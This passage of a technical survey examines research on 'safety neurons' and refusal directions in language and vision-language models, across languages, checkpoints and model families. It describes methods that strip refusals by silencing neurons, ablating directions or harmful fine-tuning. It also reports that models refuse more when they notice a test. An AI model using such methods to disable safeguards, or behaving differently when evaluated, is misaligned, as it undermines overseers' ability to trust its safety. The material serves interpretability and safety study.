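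In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied MLP neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both images and text, in ten languages. They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation by the length of its output vector, then selected the top 3% in each layer on harmful requests, excluding any that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless ones. The correlation between the number of selected neurons and the rate of harmful replies was −0.81 when the harm came mainly from the image and −0.70 when it came mainly from the text.

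However, this number reflects how much the harmful and harmless lists differ, not simply how many neurons produce refusals, because both lists have the same fixed length. With 300 neurons in each list, a language has 20 "safety neurons" if the lists share 280 and 30 if they share 270. The correlation may therefore mean that a model refuses more reliably in languages where it processes harmful and harmless requests more differently. That could be true even if the same number of neurons affected refusal in every language.

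An appendix to *Who Transfers Safety?* gives the overlap between the harmful and harmless lists as 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, averaged over three models. If both lists contain the top 3%, as the rule requires, the same arithmetic means Bengali should have about 70% more safety neurons than English. That contradicts the paper's claim that less safe languages have fewer of them.

### Training the shared neurons

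The training in *Who Transfers Safety?* covered the whole English set of safety neurons, not only those shared with other languages. The researchers froze the other weights and trained the models on the 802 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, in English and in translation. The average percentages of harmful replies on MultiJail were:

| Model | Before training | English safety neurons trained | Same number of random neurons trained | All weights trained |
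|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 3.8 |

Training the chosen neurons worked best in all three models. But in Gemma and Llama, training random neurons gave more than 60% of that improvement, which means much of the benefit in those two models came from the training data.

The researchers may also have trained nearly all of the original top 3% of attention neurons, including many general-purpose ones, rather than the smaller set their selection rule implies. Attention holds about a sixth of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so 3% of attention is about 0.5% of the model, close to the 0.51% they report training. Subtracting the neurons that matter for harmless prompts would have left only about a twentieth of that.

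Refusal also spread to languages left out of the training. When the researchers excluded Bengali, Llama's rate of harmful replies in Bengali still fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that training transfers refusal from English through the shared neurons. However, this test did not include a comparison with random neurons, so it does not show that the shared neurons were responsible for the transfer.

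Xie and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to shared neurons. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, and compared several limits on which neurons it could affect. The table shows average percentages of harmful replies on MultiJail.

| Neurons that training could affect | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 26.5 |
| Those on all six language lists | 7.5 | 5.3 |
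| The same number from the English list | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Those on at least one list | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons worked better than the English ones, but only by 0.8 points in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama. Their advantage was clearer in math, where Qwen's score on school-level problems in several languages rose from 56% to 58% with the shared neurons but fell to 45% with the English ones.

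Training the shared neurons also reduced harmful replies in five languages that Xie and colleagues hadn't used to find them: Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian. The average share of harmful replies fell from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama.

In the vision-language model that Shi and colleagues trained, the choice of neurons mattered little. When the harm came mainly from the image, the share of harmful replies fell from 30.7% to 6.2% with safety neurons and to 7.7% with layer-matched random neurons.

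### Refusal directions across languages

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction transfers between many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, derived a direction from English prompts. When they removed it while models answered in 13 other languages, refusals largely disappeared. Directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

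Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal still fails in some languages because the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Yoruba scored higher than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The score therefore can't explain why one language is less safe than another.

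Ivanova repeated the experiment with languages in which the model rarely refuses. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B complied with after she removed a direction derived from each language.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
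| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. Ivanova concludes that directions from the two least safe languages don't reliably change refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The study covers only one model, and machine translation may have changed some of the prompts.

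Models may differ in how much they share refusal across languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that refusal works independently of language only in architectures that keep safety and language features fairly separate. Sharing between languages was greatest in the middle layers, but safety signals were strongest in other layers. A study of only one layer could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much languages share.

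### Does sharing explain transfer?

A shared neuron can have the same effect on refusal in two languages but respond more strongly in one of them. Suppose the refusal logit minus the compliance logit equals the neuron's activation minus 2. If a harmful request gives the neuron an activation of 3 in English and 1 in Tajik, the differences are 1 and −1, so the model refuses in English and complies in Tajik. Silencing the neuron would end the refusal in English, and raising its activation by 2 would produce a refusal in Tajik.

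Ivanova's results partly fit this picture. Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The later layers could therefore often turn a refusal signal into a refusal in these languages, so the problem is at least partly that harmful requests produce too weak a signal. The remaining compliance suggests that some later steps also work less well.

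The evidence for individual neurons is weaker. Xie and colleagues averaged the activations of the shared neurons during English and Chinese refusals, then added a multiple of those averages while the models answered in other languages. Harmful replies fell from 20% to 12% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 36% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the same test on other neurons, it isn't clear how much of the reduction depended on the shared neurons.

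Shared safety neurons explain why one intervention can affect several languages, but researchers haven't shown that they are why safety training transfers between languages. Researchers could test this directly by training either the shared neurons or an equal number of equally high-ranking English safety neurons that aren't shared, then measuring refusal in a language used for neither selection nor training.

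### Text and images

Vision-language models convert an image into vectors that pass through the same layers as the text. Li and colleagues searched ten of these models for neurons that affect refusals of harmful text and of harmful images. To isolate the effect of the image, they paired each of 2,417 harmful pictures with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown.

The search ran in three rounds to catch backup neurons. Before each new round, the neurons already found were reset to their average values on safe requests. A neuron counted only if its effect on the opening of a refusal stood out from the effects of 300 control neurons. The first round found only 38–78% of the text neurons, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

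Each model had 48 to 130 text neurons, and resetting all of them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same collections. The drop was smaller on Do-Not-Answer in every model. The search with images found at most nine neurons per model, and none in two of the models. Resetting these neurons reduced refusals of similar images by 3 to 40 points, but on new images the change ranged from a 6.3-point fall to a 3.7-point rise.

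Li and colleagues don't report how many neurons the two sets share, but they tested how each set affects the other kind of harm. The table shows selected results for new harmful images with the neutral request.

| Model | Refusals before (%) | Change after resetting text neurons (points) | Change after resetting image neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1 | −26.4 | None found |
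| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4 | +0.2 | None found |

Resetting the text neurons lowered refusals of these images by an average of 20 points across all ten models. Resetting the image neurons had almost no effect on average on refusals of harmful text. Models also refused more often when the image contained a written harmful request than when it showed a harmful scene, which suggests that written words in an image activate the mechanism for refusing harmful text.

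If the text neurons help a model refuse harmful images, the search with images should have found some of them. It found none, possibly because it tested neurons one at a time. Each may have had too small an effect on image refusals to stand out from the controls, even though resetting all of them together had a large effect. The small number of image neurons is therefore weak evidence that few neurons are involved in image refusals.

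Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal of images is spread over at least 50 directions in the residual stream, compared with about five for text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 image directions lowered refusals by 53 points, compared with 33 for five. But removing more random directions also lowered refusals more. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the reduction is 25 points for one image direction, 22 for five and 28 for 50, so a single direction accounts for most of the effect. Three other models showed larger effects with more image directions, but those results have no random comparison.

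Shi and colleagues found a moderate overlap between the safety neurons for requests whose harm came mainly from the image and those for requests whose harm came mainly from the text. Both kinds of request contained an image and text, so neurons that respond to the wording could appear in both sets. Silencing the safety neurons raised the rate of harmful replies from 31% to 51% when the harm came mainly from the image, and from 20% to 58% when it came mainly from the text.

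## Do related checkpoints and other model families have the same safety neurons?

Two versions of the same pretrained model can share safety neurons, but measured overlaps range from under 10% to over 95%. The overlap depends on how much training separates the two versions and on how researchers pick the neurons. Separately pretrained models have no common neuron numbering, so researchers can only compare how strongly refusal depends on a small set of neurons and where those neurons are. By these measures, models from one family can differ as much as models from different families.

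### Comparing neurons by number

Researchers identify a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer, but the order of neurons within a layer has no meaning. If we swap neurons 1 and 3 in the toy MLP from the first section by exchanging their rows in all three weight matrices, the contributions still add up to (3.74, −1.22), so the model behaves exactly as before. Similarly, the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama-2-7B could be in any order without changing the model's replies.

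The role a neuron takes on depends partly on the random weights that pretraining starts from, so the 500th neuron in a Llama layer doesn't correspond to the 500th in a Qwen layer. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and doesn't reorder the neurons, so the 500th neuron in a chat model's layer corresponds to the 500th in the same layer of its base model, although training may have changed what it does.

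*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 with two models derived from it, Fast-dLLM and Dream, which generate text by filling in many positions over several passes. With about 0.8% of neurons selected in each model, the overlap with Qwen2.5 was 41.8% for Fast-dLLM and 30.9% for Dream, far more than chance would produce. Two unrelated models, Llama and LLaDA, had an overlap of 0%. Because neuron numbering is arbitrary, unrelated models would have an overlap near zero even if their neurons had identical roles, so this result is not evidence that they refuse in a different way.

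### Five training runs with different seeds

Chen and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO five times with different random seeds and ranked the neurons by change score each time. The sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95% between runs, and the rank correlation, which measures how similarly the runs ordered the neurons, was also above 95%. They conclude that safety neurons are already common in base models and that alignment uses them.

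The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because all five runs started from the same pretrained weights and used (IA)³, which favors neurons that were already very active. (IA)³ also normally starts every multiplier at 1, so changing the seed may have changed little besides the order of the training examples.

The high overlap therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning would produce the same safety neurons in each run, or that a second pretraining run would produce similar ones. To test the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to match neurons by how they respond to the same text, because neuron indices don't correspond between separately pretrained models.

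### Overlap between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. The overlap between related checkpoints is much lower when training can change more than the size of the activations:

| Checkpoints compared | Study | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Five (IA)³ runs | Chen and colleagues | Over 95% |
| Qwen2.5 and Fast-dLLM | *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | 30.9% |
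| Qwen2.5-3B, base and instruct | Herring and colleagues | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and instruct | Herring and colleagues | 8.5% |

The amount of training can't explain the whole pattern. Teaching a model to generate text by diffusion is a drastic change, yet the overlaps between the original and diffusion models are higher than those between base and instruct models. The studies also used different selectors, and some selectors are unstable within a single model. When *NeST* reran its selector on Qwen2.5-7B with a new random seed, the two sets of neurons had a Jaccard index of 63.3%.

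Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons with others in the same layers. But the neurons selected before and after fine-tuning also overlapped little for prompts about capital cities (14.5% in Llama and 29% in Qwen), a subject that safety training is unlikely to affect much. Some of the turnover probably occurs because the selection method kept only the top 200 neurons. A neuron can drop out of the top 200 and still respond to harmful prompts, so these results don't contradict Kazemi and colleagues' finding that refusal neurons in chat models already separate harmful from ordinary prompts in the base model.

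### What happens to the neurons after fine-tuning

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked a fixed set of neurons through fine-tuning that destroyed refusal. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's MLP activations and picked the neurons it most strongly associated with harmful requests, which made up between 0.65% and 0.85% of the neurons in each of five models. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with compliant answers, after which an average of 95% of harmful coding requests succeeded.

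Between 43.7% and 55.2% of the selected neurons were less active after the fine-tuning, which Tian and colleagues describe as suppression. But random changes in activation would also have made about half of the neurons less active, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fewer than half became less active. Activity in a few neurons could still have fallen sharply, but the percentages alone are not evidence that harmful fine-tuning works by suppressing these neurons.

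The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In three of them, classifiers trained on the late layers scored above 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), even though the models complied with 97–98% of the requests on one benchmark. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing, without removing the recognition. Because the researchers retrained the classifiers after fine-tuning, these scores don't show that the same neurons still carried the information.

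Other studies tested whether neurons found in one model also affect models derived from it. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues report in *NeuroStrike* that interventions found on one model also weakened refusal in 11 fine-tuned and five distilled relatives. *NeST* identified safety neurons in ten original models, then retrained only those neurons in versions that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Fine-tuning had raised the average jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 53.8%, and the retraining lowered it to 0.8%. This is weaker evidence that the neurons kept their role, because *NeST* did not compare them with random neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, training random neurons gave more than 60% of the benefit of training the selected ones in two of three models.

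In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. Its neurons correspond to those of the model it started from, and to the teacher's only if both have the same ancestor. Merging, which combines the weights of related models, and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, normally keep the neuron numbering. But both can change activations and so reorder neurons near a selector's cutoff. Liu and colleagues note that perturbation probing works on models with 4-bit weights, but they don't compare the neurons it picks before and after quantization.

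### Differences between model families

In models from different families, Liu and colleagues silenced the 50 neurons that perturbation probing ranked highest. The logit gap fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and by 0% in Gemma-2-9B. They think Qwen concentrates refusal in a few MLP neurons, Llama spreads it more widely, and normalization shields it in Gemma-2.

Part of this contrast comes from how the neurons were selected. A repeat of the test on six models used neurons chosen by integrated gradients. The table also gives each model's FFN/Skip ratio, which is explained below.

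| Model | FFN/Skip ratio | Fall in gap, perturbation probing | Fall in gap, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% | 43% |

With perturbation probing, refusal looks much more concentrated in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.2-3B, but with integrated gradients the order reverses. The smallest Qwen model also shows a weaker effect than either Llama model under integrated gradients. (The paper's figure for Llama-3.2-3B under perturbation probing varies from 34% to 47% between experiments.)

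Perturbation probing may suit Qwen better because it scores only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Silencing the chosen neurons in Llama-3.2-3B had an effect 11–37% larger than the sum of their direct effects, so more of their influence seems to pass through later layers. The method also focuses on the first token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing neurons chosen for a later token of the refusal changed the outcome on 14 of 16 prompts, while silencing those chosen for the first token changed none. Qwen showed the opposite tendency.

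The zero effect in Gemma-2-9B is hard to explain by normalization alone. *Leverage Is Not Reach* describes the same rescaling of MLP outputs in Gemma-3-4B, where silencing did lower the gap. In Gemma-2-9B, silencing 200 neurons involved in correcting users' false claims lowered the gap for that behavior by 58%, so the rescaling doesn't cancel the effect of silencing for every behavior.

The selector may also have picked the wrong neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues warn that their standard score gives false positives in Gemma's early layers because it ignores the rescaling. They propose a correction that raises and lowers each activation slightly and measures the change in the gap. A zero from the uncorrected score would be weak evidence that Gemma-2 has no safety neurons. Liu and colleagues report no effect in Gemma-4 either, but Li and colleagues reset neurons they had found with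 a different method and lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusals of harmful images by 26 percentage points.

### The FFN/Skip ratio

Liu and colleagues propose a quick way to predict how much silencing will matter in a given model. FFN, for feed-forward network, is another name for the MLP, and the skip connection is the path that carries the residual stream past each layer. The ratio is

FFN/Skip = |d · m| / |d · h|

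Here h is the residual stream entering the last layer and m is the output of that layer's MLP. The vector d converts each into a contribution to the logit gap. If the incoming stream contributes 10 to the gap and the last MLP adds 6, the ratio is 0.6. A higher ratio means that the last layer computes more of the refusal signal, relative to what earlier layers have already written into the stream. The formula ignores signs, so an MLP that subtracted 6 from the gap would also give 0.6, even though it would work against refusal.

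Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of silencing (R² = 0.81), but there are large exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher ratio than Qwen3-4B, but its gap fell much less. Gemma-3-4B has a ratio of only 0.20, yet its gap fell as much as Llama-3.2-3B's. Among the six models in the table, R² is only about 0.11 for perturbation probing. The strong overall fit probably depends largely on the other models, such as the Gemma models in which silencing had no effect.

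It is also unclear what the successful version of the ratio measures. The formula contains only the last MLP's output, but Liu and colleagues write that the ratio captures the last layer's total contribution, including signals that attention passes on from earlier neurons. They add that a version based only on the MLP had an R² of 0.52. Other researchers would need to settle this definition before using the ratio to predict results in new models.

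### Model size

Larger models don't consistently spread refusal over more neurons. Silencing 50 neurons had almost the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, although the 7B model's ratio is more than four times as high. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences among Qwen models mainly to the alignment training used for each generation, since the ratio doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. But the 7B and 14B models belong to the same generation, and generations also differ in pretraining, so five models aren't enough to identify the cause.

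Herring and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes and also found no clear trend. With neurons chosen from their larger prompt set, refusals fell least in the two 3B models. They silenced 0.1% of each model's neurons, which is about 130 neurons in the smallest Llama model and 2,300 in the largest. The results therefore show that a fixed share of neurons matters at every size tested, but not whether a large model needs more such neurons than a small one.

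### Where the neurons are

Studies disagree about which layers contain the safety neurons, even when they examine the same or closely related models:

| Model | Study | What the selector measures | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Chen and colleagues | Change during DPO | Many layers, mostly deep |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zhao and colleagues | Effect of removal on the layer's output | Early layers matter most |
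| Llama-3.1-8B | *NeuronTune* | Contribution score | All layers, densest in the middle |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | Direct effect on the first token | Seven of the top 15 in the last layer |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Herring and colleagues | Difference between prompts | 90% in the last quarter |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Herring and colleagues | Difference between prompts | 95% in the last quarter |
| Gemma-7B | Chen and colleagues | Change during DPO | Mostly the first and last layers |

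Llama-3.1-8B provides the clearest comparison. *NeuronTune* (2025) mapped 2,000 safety neurons in the instruct version and found that they were most concentrated in the middle layers, while perturbation probing found many of its top-ranked neurons at the very end of the network. The architecture is the same, so the difference most likely comes from how each method selects neurons. By contrast, Herring and colleagues' rule, which picks late neurons whatever the topic, selects neurons at similar positions in two model families.

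Even with the same selector, architecture may affect which layers contain the highest-ranked neurons. Gemma's were in shallower layers than those in Llama-2 and Mistral, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its different design explains this. Gemma-7B has eight neurons per layer for each residual-stream dimension, compared with 2.7 in Llama-2 and 3.5 in Mistral, and it uses GELU instead of SiLU. But change scores also depend on how active neurons already are, so the pattern may partly reflect which layers have large activations.

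### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Most of these studies used dense models, in which every token passes through every MLP neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so a neuron can affect only the tokens sent to its expert. If a neuron has an activation of 4 whenever its expert runs, but the expert runs on only a quarter of harmful prompts, the neuron's average activation over all harmful prompts is 1. A method that selects neurons by average activation could miss it, although it may matter greatly on the prompts where its expert runs.

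In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied refusal in three mixture-of-experts models by adding steering vectors. Steering individual experts at the location that worked for the whole layer recovered an average of only 54% of the effect. The refusal signals they found also differed from the router's choices of experts. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the parts of these models. Steering doesn't identify the neurons that normally produce a signal, so the result doesn't establish how many neurons are involved. Herring and colleagues leave open whether their selector would work in this architecture.

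Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the decision to refuse may come long after the first generated token. Measurements at the end of the prompt or the start of the output could then miss neurons that act during the reasoning.

An appendix to an earlier version of *NeuroStrike* (Wu et al., 2025) compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. The activations of the selected neurons separated harmful from harmless prompts in both models, and the two plots looked similar. This suggests that the neurons still respond to harmful prompts after reasoning training, but it doesn't prove that they have the same effect on refusal.

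Li and colleagues' intervention lowered judged refusals on Do-Not-Answer equally in the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3.5-9B, but different neurons could be responsible in each version. Researchers could test this by identifying the neurons in one version and silencing them in the other, separately during the reasoning and during the final answer.

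## What else do safety neurons do?

Neurons that affect refusal also affect other behavior. Many of the neurons that change most during safety training also change most when developers train the same model to be helpful. Other studies link refusal neurons to adult content, warnings, crime and remarks about being tested. How to interpret these links depends partly on whether a single neuron has a meaning of its own, which is still an open question.

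### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Safety training can make a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues think it arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons.

Researchers trained models separately on seven sets of human preferences: two about safety, two about helpfulness, two about reasoning and one about extracting information from text. For each set, they ranked the neurons by change score. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the safety and helpfulness rankings were highly correlated, while the other rankings had much less in common with them. The training method, (IA)³, favors neurons that are already very active, which would make any two rankings somewhat alike, but this can't explain why the safety rankings resemble those for helpfulness more than those for reasoning. Gemma didn't show the same pattern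 on one safety dataset, perhaps because that dataset had only 740 examples.

Chen and colleagues took about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. If the safety and helpfulness lists each had 20,000 neurons, as in their other experiments, they shared about 75% of their neurons, compared with about 6% by chance in Llama-2. The researchers copied these neurons' activations from the model trained for helpfulness into the one trained for safety, and vice versa. A second trained model scored the replies for helpfulness.

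| Model | Activations copied from → into | Change in cost score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful → safe | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safe → helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful → safe | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe → helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful → safe | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safe → helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |

A higher cost score means that replies are less safe, so the helpful activations made all three safety-trained models more helpful and less safe. The safe activations did the opposite.

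### Does this explain the alignment tax?

The experiment shows where the two kinds of training overlap, but it mostly restates the trade-off in terms of neurons. One problem is that Chen and colleagues measured both scores on BeaverTails, whose questions are meant to provoke harmful replies. A fuller answer to such a question will often be both more helpful and less safe, whichever neurons produce it. The alignment tax usually means worse answers to ordinary requests, which this test didn't include.

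The result also follows partly from the design, because the shared neurons are among those that changed most in both kinds of training, and copying them should transfer much of the other model's behavior. A more informative test would copy the neurons that appear on only one list. If the neurons specific to helpfulness made the model more helpful without making it less safe, that would be good evidence that the conflict lies in the shared ones.

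Two goals can also share a neuron without conflict. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on every prompt, but safety requires 3 on harmful requests and helpfulness requires 1 on harmless ones. A model could satisfy both goals by learning to activate the neuron differently for each kind of request. But (IA)³ gives each neuron a single multiplier, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the activation to 3 on harmless requests too, and a multiplier of 0.5 lowers it to 1 on harmful ones too. Changes in earlier layers could still help separate the requests, but (IA)³ probably made conflict more likely than full fine-tuning would have.

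The Mistral results suggest that the conflict is not very strict. If the neurons' effects simply added up, copying in one direction would raise helpfulness by as much as copying in the other lowered it. Instead, the safety-trained model gained 7.3 points of helpfulness, while the helpful model lost only 1.1 and became much safer. Llama-2 shows a similar imbalance, but Gemma doesn't.

Studies differ on the size of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each goal as a vector and finds that the two point in partly similar directions. Adding both vectors to a model caused only mild trade-offs.

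In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found more conflict. They studied reward models, which score replies for use in training. They trained 54 small ones for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each goal's data. Nearly half of the neurons selected for the two goals were the same. This rule doesn't exclude neurons that are active on all text, so some of the overlap may have little to do with either goal. When they copied the shared neurons' activations into a model trained for both goals, the helpful and harmless versions pushed it in opposite directions, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

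Silencing the selected neurons lowered harmlessness models' scores on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly raised their scores on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the neurons suppress the opposing goal. General damage to the models may be a simpler explanation, because it would move scores toward chance, as happened with nearly all of the helpfulness scores. On one set of easy helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness models chose the better of two replies only 18% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and silencing raised this to 35%. On comparisons where the same models had scored 74%, silencing lowered the score to 62%.

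Training for both goals didn't always reduce performance much. On the easy comparisons, the models trained for both scored 88.4%, slightly above the 87.4% of the models trained only for helpfulness. Both kinds of model did badly on comparisons designed to penalize superficially helpful answers.

### What the neurons respond to and write

A neuron's meaning depends on both the text that activates it and the vector it adds to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues examined this vector for ten of the top safety neurons in Llama-2. The vectors favor tokens with no clear connection to safety, such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. The food neuron favors "sugar", "mouth" and "flesh".

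These neurons are quite different from the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, many of which have output vectors that promote insults or swearwords. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety involves more than avoiding toxic words, and say they don't know how their neurons produce it. At least eight of the ten were in the last six layers, so few later layers can process their output. They may instead affect refusal through their combined output. Suppose the first number in the residual stream stands for refusal and the second for food. Neurons with output vectors of (1, 5) and (1, −5) would each look like food neurons, one promoting food words and the other suppressing them. If both have an activation of 1, their contributions sum to (2, 0), which affects only refusal. Ten examples also can't represent a set of 20,000, and neurons can have high change scores without being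 individually important for refusal.

To find out what text activates refusal neurons, Kazemi and colleagues ran 20,000 passages from a large text collection through their models. For each neuron, they identified the tokens that produced the most extreme positive and negative values. Harmful requests produce values of one sign. In four Qwen3 models, the refusal neuron's strongest values of that sign occurred on sexual or age-restricted material.

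The text that gave a neuron values of the opposite sign often had a theme too. For several neurons, this theme was restrictions, such as content warnings, disclaimers and regulations, rather than harmless subjects in general. One neuron in Qwen3-14B, for example, takes one sign on adult material and the other on warnings about it. The organized-crime neuron in Llama-3.1-70B takes the opposite sign on a victim's or witness's account of a single incident.

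To suppress refusal, Kazemi and colleagues fixed the Qwen3-14B neuron's activation at a value with the same sign it has on warnings and disclaimers. If the neuron simply caused the kind of text that activates it, the model should have written more warnings, but it mostly complied. The text that activates a neuron is therefore an unreliable guide to what the neuron causes. The collection also consists of ordinary text, whereas in chat models these neurons respond to harmful requests mainly at the markers between the request and the reply. Looking only at the most extreme examples can also miss a neuron's other roles, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge.

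### Refusal and awareness of being tested

When some reasoning models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test, they tend to refuse more often. A safety test may therefore make them look safer than they are in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looked for MLP neurons behind this link.

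Researchers compared each neuron's activation in sentences that mention a test with its activation in the other sentences of the same reasoning, and selected the neurons with the largest standardized differences. Fixing these neurons at their average activation in those other sentences nearly eliminated remarks about testing in the reasoning models QwQ-32B and OLMo 3, and also reduced refusals in QwQ-32B.

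QwQ-32B no longer writes that it is being tested, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why it refuses less. Refusals also fell on questions where it hadn't originally mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Changing random neurons in the same layers lowered them only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while preserving what the MLPs wrote along the refusal direction. About half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about testing stayed rare. They attribute 4–10% of the drop in refusals to the loss of these remarks, though this share could be zero, and 48–57% to the refusal direction. The remaining 39–47% could come from unexpressed awareness of being tested or from other changes inside the model.

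This is good evidence that the selected set supports both behaviors, but not that each neuron does. When Feng and colleagues changed the smallest set they tested, remarks about testing fell sharply but refusals barely changed. Refusals fell only as they added lower-ranked neurons. The full set may therefore contain some neurons that mainly affect the remarks and others that mainly affect refusal. The output vectors are consistent with this, since one neuron favored "test" and "testing" while another favored "refuse" and "avoid". Feng and colleagues also warn that their method may pick neurons with several unrelated roles.

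The evidence about unexpressed awareness is weaker. The testing signal from a simple classifier that separates testing from deployment was lower after the intervention, even before the model began to reason. But changing random neurons also lowered the signal at that point, by more than half as much.

If researchers suppress a model's test awareness to see how it would normally behave, a fall in refusals is ambiguous. The model may have been refusing because it recognized a test, or the researchers may have also suppressed part of the refusal mechanism.

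### Is a single neuron a meaningful unit?

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right units to study, because they often respond to unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts:

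| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Grammar | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts. Silencing it would erase the signal for weapons and distort the signals for the other two. With thousands of neurons, a model can have many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so concepts that rarely occur together interfere little.

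*Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If two neurons represented weapons as (1, 1) and cooking as (1, −1), each neuron would respond to both topics, even though there are enough neurons for each topic to have its own.

If superposition is common, "safety neuron" can be a misleading name. Each neuron would carry part of a refusal signal along with parts of many other signals, and the refusal direction would be a more natural unit. Silencing a neuron could still stop a refusal, but it would also disturb unrelated behavior. Many researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts before studying them.

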